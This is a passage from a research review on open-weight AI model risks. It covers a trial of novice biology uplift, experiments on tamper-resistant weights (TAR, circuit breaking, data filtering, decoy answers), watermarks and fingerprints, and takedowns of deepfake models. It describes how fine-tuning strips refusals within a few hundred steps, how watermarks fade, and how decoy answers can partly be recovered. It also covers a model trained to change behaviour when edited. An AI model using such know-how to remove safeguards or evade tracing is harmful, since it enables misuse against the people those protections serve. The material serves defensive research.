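*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that researchers should measure marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds beyond existing technology or closed models. An uncensored model's answer to a dangerous question may sound alarming but add very little risk if the user could have found the same information on Wikipedia or through a search engine.

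Researchers using the method of Kapoor and colleagues first specify who might cause the harm and how. They then describe the risk without open models and the existing defences, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, and consider how easily people could defend against the added risk. Finally, they state their assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this checklist to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The six could still be correct, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased the risk.

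How much risk an open model adds depends on what it is compared with. An altered image model may add a great deal to what a novice can do with an image editor, but less to what the same person can do with a hosted generator that is easy to trick. If each release is compared only with existing models and is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each may appear to add little risk even though the whole series adds a lot. A developer deciding whether to publish one model needs to know what it adds to existing tools, while a government considering open models in general needs to know what the whole series adds.

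#### Intimate imagery

Non-consensual intimate imagery is the stronger case for added harm. The risk was already serious before open image models. Kapoor and colleagues cite a bot on the messaging service Telegram that people had used by 2020 to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models add to the risk because one person can adapt a model to depict somebody and then share it with people who lack the skill to adapt one, and there is no host to refuse their requests.

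Defences against this abuse are limited. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop their spread. They think it is feasible to act against models made specifically for the abuse and against the images themselves, although people can move to private or encrypted channels. They judged the added risk considerable in 2024, and later counts of adapters and abuse videos give no reason to lower that estimate.

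Researchers still don't know how much harm open models have added. Counting the images is not enough to estimate it, because researchers would also need to know how many of them people would have made anyway with older software or hosted models.

#### Cyber attacks

Kapoor and colleagues considered one hacking task, the automated search for software flaws, and judged the added risk from open models low. Attackers already had programs for this, and defenders could use the same programs to find and fix flaws first. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for the task. Closed models were not a perfect alternative either, because a host can't easily tell whether someone searching for flaws intends to fix or exploit them.

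That judgement assumed that defenders would keep their access to better tools and use them, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. These assumptions look weaker now that, in Epoch AI's tests, an open-weight model has turned published fixes into working browser attacks, which a search engine can't do.

The added risk from open models is therefore probably higher than it was in 2024, but tests of the models' abilities don't show whether people have used them in attacks. The ten hacking services that Lin and colleagues found show that people offer this kind of help, and the 411 applications that 10a Labs classed as malicious suggest wider interest. Neither count shows how many break-ins succeeded because of an open model. To find that out, investigators would have to identify the attacker's model and judge whether the attack would have failed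 or cost much more without it.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a rare direct test of marginal risk. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together model the process of producing a virus.

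The main measure was whether a person completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The models may still have helped a little. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the group with models succeeded. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, included both a modest disadvantage and a substantial benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished the tasks, which makes it weaker evidence than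 the main comparison.

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete them. At the completion rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is evidence against a very large benefit, but it does not show that the models gave no help.

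It also applies to models from mid-2025. If open-weight models lag by the usual several months in biology, they reached a similar level by about early 2026, and people can now download stronger ones. A later model might give more accurate advice, and people may now be better at using such models than the participants were after four hours of training.

The closed models in the trial ran without their separate safety filters, so the result is more relevant to uncensored models than a test of ordinary chatbots would be. But Hong and colleagues do not report removing the models' refusal training or training them further on biology. Refusals do not appear to have been the main obstacle. The models often gave wrong answers when a task required detailed analysis, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Removing refusals would not correct those errors or teach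 someone to handle cells, but further training on specialised data might improve the answers.

The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately. But someone more experienced than these novices might recognise a model's mistakes and get more out of its correct answers. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could enable.

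## Experiments on making released weights hard to alter or easy to trace

Before publishing a model, a developer can try to build protection into the weights so that someone who retrains or edits a copy still can't get dangerous help from it. Researchers have tried four main approaches, but most of the defences gave way within a few hundred steps of further training when outsiders tested them. Keeping dangerous material out of the original training data has held up best, but only for specialised knowledge. Researchers have also put hidden marks in models to recognise altered copies. The marks generally survive quantisation, but many fade when somebody fine-tunes or merges the model.

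### Why protection has to come before release

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by when they are applied. A developer can strengthen a model before release, supervise later fine-tuning (for instance by mixing safety examples into the training data), or repair the model afterwards. Supervision and repair suit a company that fine-tunes its hosted models for customers, because the training happens on its own computers. When someone trains a downloaded model at home, the developer can't supervise the training or repair the model.

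Developers of open-weight models have to prepare for every change a stranger might make. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that these changes include fine-tuning, editing, merging and quantisation, and that current safeguards typically fail across this range of changes.

Few developers report trying to make their released models hard to alter. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025. The developers of six mentioned selecting data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two, and no developer mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model, gpt-oss, could do after being deliberately retrained to be harmful. Developers may do more than they report, but outsiders can't check it.

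### How the defences are meant to work

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method from 2024, tries to make a model keep refusing harmful requests after someone has tampered with it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain the procedure. The software repeatedly simulates a short run of harmful fine-tuning, measures how harmful the result is, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same tampering would achieve less. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that minimise

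H(attack(θ)) + λR(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after the simulated tampering, H measures its harmfulness, R measures how much ordinary ability the original has lost, and λ sets the balance between the two. A related method, SEAM, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities.

Circuit breaking alters a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes while processing text. The developer trains small adapters so that harmful text no longer produces its usual patterns, while harmless text still does (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Ignorance*). This should make the model unable to use what it learned in training about a dangerous subject, whether or not it refuses.

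Both methods start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Data filtering instead removes that material from the pretraining text, so the model never learns it. Decoy training, published in August 2026, is designed on the assumption that people will remove the model's refusals. It trains the model to give plausible but wrong answers once they have.

### Twenty-one models under nine kinds of tampering

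Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR and circuit breaking. The team used those researchers' published weights, so the defences can't have failed because the team reproduced them badly.

The experiment covered nine kinds of tampering. Two were fine-tuning on harmless data, as an ordinary user might do, and six were different forms of fine-tuning on harmful data. The ninth disturbed the model's internal states while it ran, without changing its weights. For each model and kind of tampering, the software tried 40 configurations, a total of 7,560 trials, and kept the most harmful result for which the model's loss of ability stayed within a set limit.

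The harmfulness scale, StrongREJECT, gives each answer to a harmful request a score from 0 to 1. A refusal scores low, and an answer that complies in specific and convincing detail scores close to 1. Partial answers earn partial scores, so an average of 0.74 does not mean that the model answered 74% of the requests. The scale doesn't measure whether the answers are correct.

Hossain and colleagues limited how much ability a model could lose because crude tampering can wreck a model. When they looked only for the highest harmfulness score, one version of Qwen3 8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A model that damaged may comply with every request but be of little use. They therefore counted only results in which a model lost at most 10% of its original score, so a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5%.

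All 21 models had harmfulness scores above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness, but by less.

The added defences made little difference. The undefended Llama 3 8B chat model reached 0.88, and a version with an extended form of circuit breaking reached 0.87. TAR lowered the worst result to about 0.76, but even before any tampering, the TAR version scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answering in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Since StrongREJECT rewards specific and convincing answers, some of TAR's apparent protection may come from damage to the model's general abilities.

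Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three base and chat models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. They also tried a much weaker attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the data was harmful. A defence called Booster, with carefully chosen settings, reduced harmfulness under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Under full-strength fine-tuning, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every defence whose settings they had chosen this way.

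A defence like Booster could still help a company whose fine-tuning data accidentally contains a little harmful material. It offers much less protection against hobbyists who set out to make uncensored models. Redistributors spread each producer's work, so a defence that stops most producers still fails if one capable producer gets past it.

The main results cover fairly small models. In preliminary runs with fewer trials, models of 32 and 70 billion weights reached 0.86 and 0.93 under one kind of harmful fine-tuning, slightly higher than related models of 8 billion weights, so size alone did not protect them. In May 2026 Kuo and colleagues found that such defences also fail against changes simpler than fine-tuning, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found the same.

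### Why earlier claims were too high

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by how much harmful training a model withstands. A training step is one adjustment of the weights, normally based on a batch of several examples. Hossain and colleagues report that developers of defences often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers found that the best methods withstood only several hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the outside testers' figure and calls for more tamper-resistant models.

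Some of this gap may come from a difference in units. Casper and colleagues, whom Hossain and colleagues cite for the comparison, wrote that developers reported thousands of *examples*, while outsiders reported several hundred *steps*. At 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples are only 625 steps. But units can't explain the whole gap, because outsiders who retested particular methods, including TAR, also found them weaker than claimed.

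A likelier reason is that developers tested too few attacks. Developers who train a model against one kind of tampering tend to test it against something similar, with fixed settings, while a determined attacker tries many settings and keeps whatever works. This is why the 40 trials per pairing in TamperBench matter. Developers also used different tests. Hossain and colleagues compared the original evaluations of four well-known defences across six tests of safety or general ability and found that no two shared a test.

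Several hundred steps is also a low barrier. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. "Unlearning" tries to suppress knowledge in a finished model, but Bengio and colleagues report that people can reverse it by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples.

### Removing refusals compared with restoring knowledge

Such short training runs are enough to undo refusal training because refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place. If the model never had the knowledge, the person tampering has to add it, which takes far more training material, and that material has to be accurate.

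O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering by training language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on filtered data. The filter first searched for terms associated with dangerous biology. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. In the two-stage version, a small AI classifier then decided which of the remaining documents to remove. The term search and classifier together took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, including a good deal of harmless biology.

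The researchers tested the filtered models on biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their scores on unrelated subjects showed no clear decline.

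The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with defences added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text soon undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

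| | Removing refusals | Restoring filtered knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| What the model lacks | Willingness to answer | The facts themselves |
| What the new training must supply | Examples of compliance | A large body of accurate specialist text |
| Resistance in tests | Several hundred steps at best, by outsiders' tests | Up to 10,000 steps, by the developers' own tests |
| Main obstacle | Very little | Finding and checking the text |

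O'Brien and colleagues expect that anyone trying to restore the filtered knowledge would find good training text harder to get than computing power. The longest runs took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. For training text, they used a ready-made research collection that, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to produce. They guess that a comparable set of truly dangerous material might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Someone able to assemble it would have less need of the model. Filtering thus narrows the safety gap, because the model has less dangerous knowledge for refusals to block.

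This is the strongest result for any defence so far, but it comes from the filter's developers, and TamperBench did not test filtering. The models were also weaker than others of their size and had no chat training, and the researchers tested recall of facts rather than practical help. Results in larger commercial models are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, and they suspect that the details of the filtering, which developers seldom publish, make a large difference.

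### Where filtering does not help

A model that lacks some knowledge can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer alone but easy with a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, and anyone who connects such a model to a search tool can give it the same advantage. Adding circuit breaking prevented the model from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both supplied the abstracts and fine-tuned the model. They point out that a person who can find the right text could read it without a model. That is reassuring for a single abstract, but less so if the model can combine many papers that its user would struggle to understand.

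Filtering also does little to prevent behaviour that needs no rare knowledge. Models trained on text without toxic material can still write abuse, and some were easier to trick than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, while a tendency to insult people or comply with requests can emerge from almost any text. Removing hacking knowledge would also make a model worse at finding and fixing flaws, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

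Removing a real person's pictures from the original training data would hardly matter, because a user can train an adapter to learn that person's likeness from a small set of pictures. Removing sexual images might make a generator worse at producing them, which could still reduce abuse, but no published test seems to have measured how well this effect lasts after fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that, among the image and video models people commonly use for deepfakes, only Flux and Alibaba's Wan had documentation that mentioned selecting data for safety, in no more than three sentences each.

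Besides keeping their models ignorant of dangerous biology, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching them false biology. This added no clear protection, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous-biology test. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology familiarised the models with the subject and made the right options easier to guess.

### Decoy answers

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) had more success with false information by tying it to the removal of refusals. The method simulates a common weight edit that removes refusals, as TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning. While the simulated edit is in place, the model learns to give fluent answers with one critical element wrong, such as a quantity or the order of steps. Separate training preserves the unedited model's refusals and ordinary answers.

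One experiment shows that a model can learn to change its behavior when it is edited. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker phrase only when an edit was simulated. On new prompts, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of answers before a real edit and 99.98% afterwards.

In the main test, Russinovich removed the refusals from eight models and asked them for hazardous chemical and biological procedures. He used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each answer contained a fatal flaw, meaning an error that would make the procedure fail.

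| Model, with refusals removed | Fatally flawed answers, no decoy training | With decoy training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% |
| gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7% | 65% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14% | 20% |

Seven of the eight met the target of at least 40% and had acceptable effects on ordinary use. Even at 51%, a user can't tell which half of the answers to trust, and acting on a wrong one wastes time and materials. Measuring compliance would not detect this protection, because the altered model doesn't refuse to answer.

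Patient users can partly get around the defence. By comparing dozens of answers to the same request, Russinovich recovered a complete correct procedure for 2 of 24 requests on Qwen3-14B and 15 of 24 on Qwen3.5-27B. The defence also fails altogether if an unprotected copy of the model is already public. It doesn't protect against trick prompts or people who already have correct information to train on.

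A decoy procedure may be dangerous to attempt even though it fails, and Russinovich says real use would need stricter control over what the false answers contain. A researcher who removed the refusals for legitimate work would also get false answers. The results come from the method's inventor, and earlier defences also looked strong at this stage.

### Watermarks in the text a model writes

A developer that can't prevent alterations may still want to know which model a copy or a piece of text came from. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's output. In a common type, a secret key marks a quarter of the vocabulary as favoured at each position in the text, and the model chooses favoured words slightly more often than it otherwise would. In a text of *T* words, a detector with the key counts the favoured ones, *g*, and calculates

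z = (g − 0.25T) / √(0.1875T)

Ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 50 favoured words. If there are 80, *z* is 4.9, which chance would almost never produce.

On a hosted model, the host's software adds the pattern as the model writes. Anyone running a downloaded model could switch that software off, so the developer has to train the model to produce the pattern by itself. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested whether such watermarks last. They put several kinds into Llama 2 7B, altered the model in ordinary ways, and had each version write 100 passages. These are the shares that the detector recognised for two of the watermarks, one trained into the model and one, GaussMark, added by editing its weights directly:

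| Change to the model | Trained watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Even merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Merge consisting mostly of the original | 4% | 10% |
| LoRA fine-tuning on mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics | 55% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning on general web text | 22% | 29% |

The researchers set the detector to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked text, so a detection rate of 4% means that the watermark is gone. Quantisation does little harm to the watermark because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour. The figures for mathematics overstate how well the watermark survives, because the researchers tested it on news-style text. It faded more when the fine-tuned model wrote about mathematics.

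Merging has since become less of a problem. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, simulated a merge at every step while training the watermark into Llama 3.1 8B. With one common merging method, this raised the detection rate by an average of 25 percentage points over ordinary watermark training. Fine-tuning is still a serious weakness. Although nobody in these experiments was trying to remove the watermark, fine-tuning cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the new training and to 28–40% on other subjects.

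### Fingerprints in the model itself

A fingerprint identifies the model rather than its text. In the usual method, a developer trains the model to give a particular reply to a secret prompt, then sends that prompt to a suspect chatbot. The developer doesn't need the chatbot's weights, so this can work on a commercial service that hides which model it runs. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes fine-tuning as the main test of whether fingerprints last, and recommends also testing them against quantisation and merging.

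Quantisation again has little effect on fingerprints. *FPEdit* (2025) and *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) each present a fingerprint that survives it, and most models in the second study also kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning. Merging affects fingerprints more. The FPEdit fingerprint weakened as the unmarked model's share of the merge grew, although a rival fingerprint based on words that rarely appear in training data stayed fully detectable.

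Results for older fingerprints conflict. In *DNF* (2026), a fingerprint based on natural-sounding prompts dropped to 0% after two further rounds of LoRA training, while IF, which is based on rare words, stayed at 100% and survived merging well. *KinGuard* (2026) found a version of IF unreliable after fine-tuning and quickly lost in merging. Both papers promoted their own fingerprints and they used different models and training data, so neither settles which older method is best. Developers' and outsiders' results may differ here too. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that earlier tests had mostly covered ordinary changes, and that ten fingerprinting methods failed against a host determined to defeat them.

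When the weights of two models are available, researchers can use statistical tests to show whether the models were trained independently or one was made from the other. These tests don't need an identifying mark in the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, checking one pair takes little computation, but mapping all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. The methods also handle merged models badly, because they mostly assume that each model has a single parent.

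Everyone who downloads a model normally gets the same file, so a fingerprint can show which base model a copy came from but not who altered it. Uploaders of uncensored models often name the base model anyway, so tracing is more useful against services that conceal it, such as the role-play site that ran two uncensored models under new names. A match does not disable the copy, although a repository or a court may be able to act on the evidence. A model on a private computer keeps working, and outsiders are unlikely to get a chance to test it.

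## What happened when models were withdrawn

In May 2025 Civitai began deleting image models made to imitate real people, at least 50,000 in all. By July, users had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Other popular models have also reappeared elsewhere after being withdrawn, because somebody had kept a copy. But a takedown can do some good even if it doesn't remove every copy.

A takedown erases a model only if no copy remains available. It can still reduce the number of users by making the model harder to find, because some people give up when a simple search turns up nothing. A ban may also slow the supply of new models if people stop making what they can't easily share or sell. Counting surviving copies shows only whether a model was erased. Measuring the other effects requires comparing the numbers of users and new uploads before and after the takedown, which few people have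 done.

### Two early withdrawals

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files through a peer-to-peer network. People who download a file on such a network also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy that a company can delete. Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a tool for downloading the weights, but the model kept spreading.

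The restrictions on LLaMA mainly affected people who followed them. The students who made Vicuna at first published only the differences between their weights and LLaMA's, so users had to get LLaMA's weights separately. Meta openly released a successor, Llama 2, in July 2023. Few people needed the leaked LLaMA weights after that, so nobody can tell whether longer enforcement would have led fewer people to use them.

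Runway, a company that had helped develop Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 in October 2022 and removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024 without a public explanation. Programs that automatically downloaded the model from Runway's page stopped working until somebody changed the address, but anyone could still get the model from copies other people uploaded.

The Stable Diffusion family remains in heavy use. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected sexual images of real people that users posted on 4chan in early 2026, and ran software that guesses which generator made each picture. The software attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to Stable Diffusion or its larger successor, SDXL. Nobody had withdrawn SDXL, and the published figures don't separately measure use of version 1.5, the withdrawn model.

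### Civitai bans models of real people

Civitai was a much bigger case because it removed a whole category of models from the site where most people looked for them. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, report that Civitai had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month by November 2024. Users could buy the site's virtual currency and offer it as a reward for a model or picture they wanted. Of 4,847 such requests up to January 2025, 323 asked for depictions of real people, and a small group of users posted most of those requests. In 24 of the 323, the requester had attached pictures that Civitai rated as adult content.

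Civitai had always forbidden sexual deepfakes, but its rules let people upload one model that reproduced a person's face and another that depicted a sexual act, Maiberg explains in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (2025). Anyone could download both, combine them at home and post the results elsewhere. Maiberg had watched people in online groups for sexual deepfakes teach one another to do this and link to the models on Civitai.

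In spring 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content under pressure from a company that handled its card payments. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it also stopped people from earning money with likenesses of real people and made such content harder to find. The payment company cut Civitai off anyway. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that card payments were to stop on 23 May, after which users could not buy the site's currency or start new memberships.

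On 22 May Civitai banned all models and images of real people. The ban, announced in Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), covers famous and private people, harmless and sexual pictures, and fan art of film characters who look like the actor. Civitai cited new laws in the United States and Europe, but it also wrote that other payment companies would not continue talks without the change, and that it had to complete it that week. Pressure from payment companies therefore best explains the timing, though the laws may have contributed to those companies' concerns.

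Tensor.Art, a smaller competitor, soon faced the same demand. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that the site "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities because of pressure from payment processors.

### The copies on Hugging Face

Some users had begun organising an archive earlier in May, when Civitai first tightened its rules. Civitai had promised uploaders continued access to their models for a short period, but many models became inaccessible to everyone else almost at once, leaving the archivists less time than they expected. Maiberg quotes a member of the archiving project as saying there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up".

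The models that volunteers managed to save soon reappeared. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that volunteers had moved models to Hugging Face in batches, using software written for the purpose. They gave the copies uninformative names such as "Test model", so visitors to Hugging Face could not tell whom a model depicted or find it by searching for a celebrity. A separate website listed what each file was and where to download it.

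The journalist found the copies with the help of Wagner and Cetinic, who had recorded details of Civitai's models before the ban and supplied a list of the deleted ones. The figure of at least 50,000 deletions also comes from that list. It is well above the 33,804 models that carried Civitai's flag for real people in January, probably because the ban also covered unflagged models and people kept uploading new models until May.

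On these figures, about a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. At least that share survived, because volunteers were still uploading and many more copies presumably stayed on private computers. The figure of about 5,000 also appears in Kamachee et al. and in Wagner and Cetinic, but both papers took it from 404 Media's reporting, so neither confirms it independently.

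Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content created without explicit consent, but in July 2025 they did not expressly prohibit models of real people. Most of the re-uploaded models depicted female celebrities. Two depicted Vladimir Putin, and a model that reproduces a politician's face might be used for satire.

More than a week after 404 Media's report, the models were still available. The news site Transformer then sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had reviewed, including one designed to make sexual images of a teenage-looking version of an actress. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* records that by 24 July the company had removed some but not all of them. A few accounts seemed to have uploaded much of the material, and Hugging Face had not banned the prolific ones that Transformer reviewed. A spokesperson said the company's team was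 always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked people to report any they found.

Responding only to reports works badly when uploaders disguise what they share. A visitor who finds a file called "Test model" has no reason to report it, while the people who want it can look it up on the other website.

### How much the ban hindered users

Maiberg called the ban a major blow to the whole system for making sexual deepfakes, though he expected the effect to be temporary. Some evidence suggests a narrower effect, that the ban mainly hurt casual users, who had relied on finding a ready-made model with a simple search. In a Telegram group for sexual deepfakes, people urged one another to download what they could, then complained that the models were already gone. Anyone looking for a surviving copy now had to know about a separate website.

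Nobody seems to have measured how many users gave up. A useful test would compare downloads of the same models on Civitai before the ban and on Hugging Face afterwards. On Civitai, the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted had averaged more than 400 downloads each by the end of 2024. If the re-uploaded copies got only a few dozen each over a similar period, the ban would have made a considerable difference to casual users even though the models remained available.

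The best later evidence comes from Cui and colleagues, who collected 41 days of posts from a 4chan board for sexual requests. Users shared 4,216 working links to models. Publishers described 1,451 of these models as made for adult content, and 864 of those were adapters for a particular person. Nearly all the adult models came through one archive for models that other sites had taken down. About 900 of the archive's models (63%) had disappeared from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded.

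This shows that removed models still circulate, but 63% is not a survival rate. The researchers sampled only working links, so their data could not include models that had vanished completely. To calculate a survival rate, they would have needed to start with a list of deleted models, such as Wagner and Cetinic's, and check how many were still available.

People also still seem to use ready-made adapters. SDXL, the most common base model for these adapters, accounted for 36.4% of the celebrity images and 18.2% of the images of other people. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the supply of celebrity adapters, which is plausible because few adapters exist for private individuals.

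Casual users who can't run a model can also post a photograph on the board and ask for a sexual image, which somebody with the skill makes for them. One person with a saved adapter can therefore serve many who would never have found it. Some newer tools can turn one photograph into a short video without an adapter. Cui and colleagues classified 55.8% of the sexual images and videos as showing people who were not celebrities. Their classifier was right in 88% of a small test, so the exact share is uncertain.

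The ban therefore probably made celebrity adapters harder to find, at least for some months. It could do little to protect a private person whose former classmate has a photograph of them and an image-to-video model. There is no evidence that the ban reduced the total number of sexual deepfakes, and the growth of tools that work from a single photograph would make a reduction hard to detect.

### A new law, a closed website and three forums

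Another way to act against sexual deepfakes is to remove websites that share them. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied whether activity on 4chan and two unnamed forums, called A and B, fell after two events in 2025. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, without consent. On 5 May MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a company withdrew an essential service.

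A simple comparison of activity before and after would mislead, because a whole website may be growing or shrinking for unrelated reasons. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore used the synthetic control method. For each section of a site that carried sexual deepfakes, they built an artificial comparison out of the site's other pornographic sections. The comparison for week *t* is a mixture

Ŷ(t) = a₁Y₁(t) + a₂Y₂(t) + … + aₙYₙ(t)

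where Y₁(t) to Yₙ(t) are the numbers of posts in the other sections that week. The shares a₁ to aₙ can't be negative and add up to 1. Software chose them so that the mixture followed the deepfake section as closely as possible before 28 April. If the two then separated, the researchers took the gap as the effect of the events.

To judge whether a gap was unusual, they divided the average squared gap after the events by the average squared gap before. If the mixture was typically off by 10 posts a week before and 50 afterwards, the ratio is 25. They then repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as though it had been the deepfake section. If the deepfake section had the largest ratio among the 27 sections, the probability of that happening by luck would be 1 in 27, a p-value of 0.037.

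| Site and section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly gap | Rank of the ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, sexual requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |
| Forum A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Forum A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Forum B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Forum B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
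| Forum B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Forum B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |

Over the 23 weeks after the events, activity rose well above the comparison in five of the seven cases. On forum A, the gap was about half the section's average weekly posts over the whole study. It was about a third on 4chan and about a ninth in forum B's "AI-generated" section. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section and found that 86.1% were requests for sexual deepfakes, often of a wife, colleague or classmate.

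The result is strong evidence against a large drop in activity on these sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also write in places that the law and the closure caused the rise, but the result is weaker evidence for that. AI image and video tools were improving throughout 2025, which would have increased posts in the deepfake sections and had much less effect on ordinary pornography, so a comparison built from ordinary pornography can't remove that effect.

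The timing also makes the results hard to interpret. Forum A began to diverge from its comparison in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote and around the time of a British deadline for websites to assess illegal content. When the researchers moved the starting date back to 16 March, the gap in posts grew slightly, to 763 a week. They could not tell whether users had anticipated the American law, reacted to the British one or responded to something else. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the events. With only ten sections to compare, its p-value could not have been lower than 0.1.

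Uploaders on forum B choose their own labels. Some may have switched from "Celebrities" to "AI-generated", which would shrink the first section and enlarge the second even if what people posted didn't change.

People moving from MrDeepfakes cannot easily explain the whole increase either. That site collected 48,734 posts over about seven years, roughly 130 a week, while forum A alone had 737 more posts a week than its comparison. Unless MrDeepfakes had become much busier towards the end, or its posts were much larger, most of the growth came from elsewhere. The researchers counted posts and contributors but did not follow individual users between sites.

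The study also found no sign that the three sites were taking images down. It ended in September 2025, before the American law began requiring websites to remove images in May 2026, so it measured the effect of announcing the law more than the effect of enforcing it.

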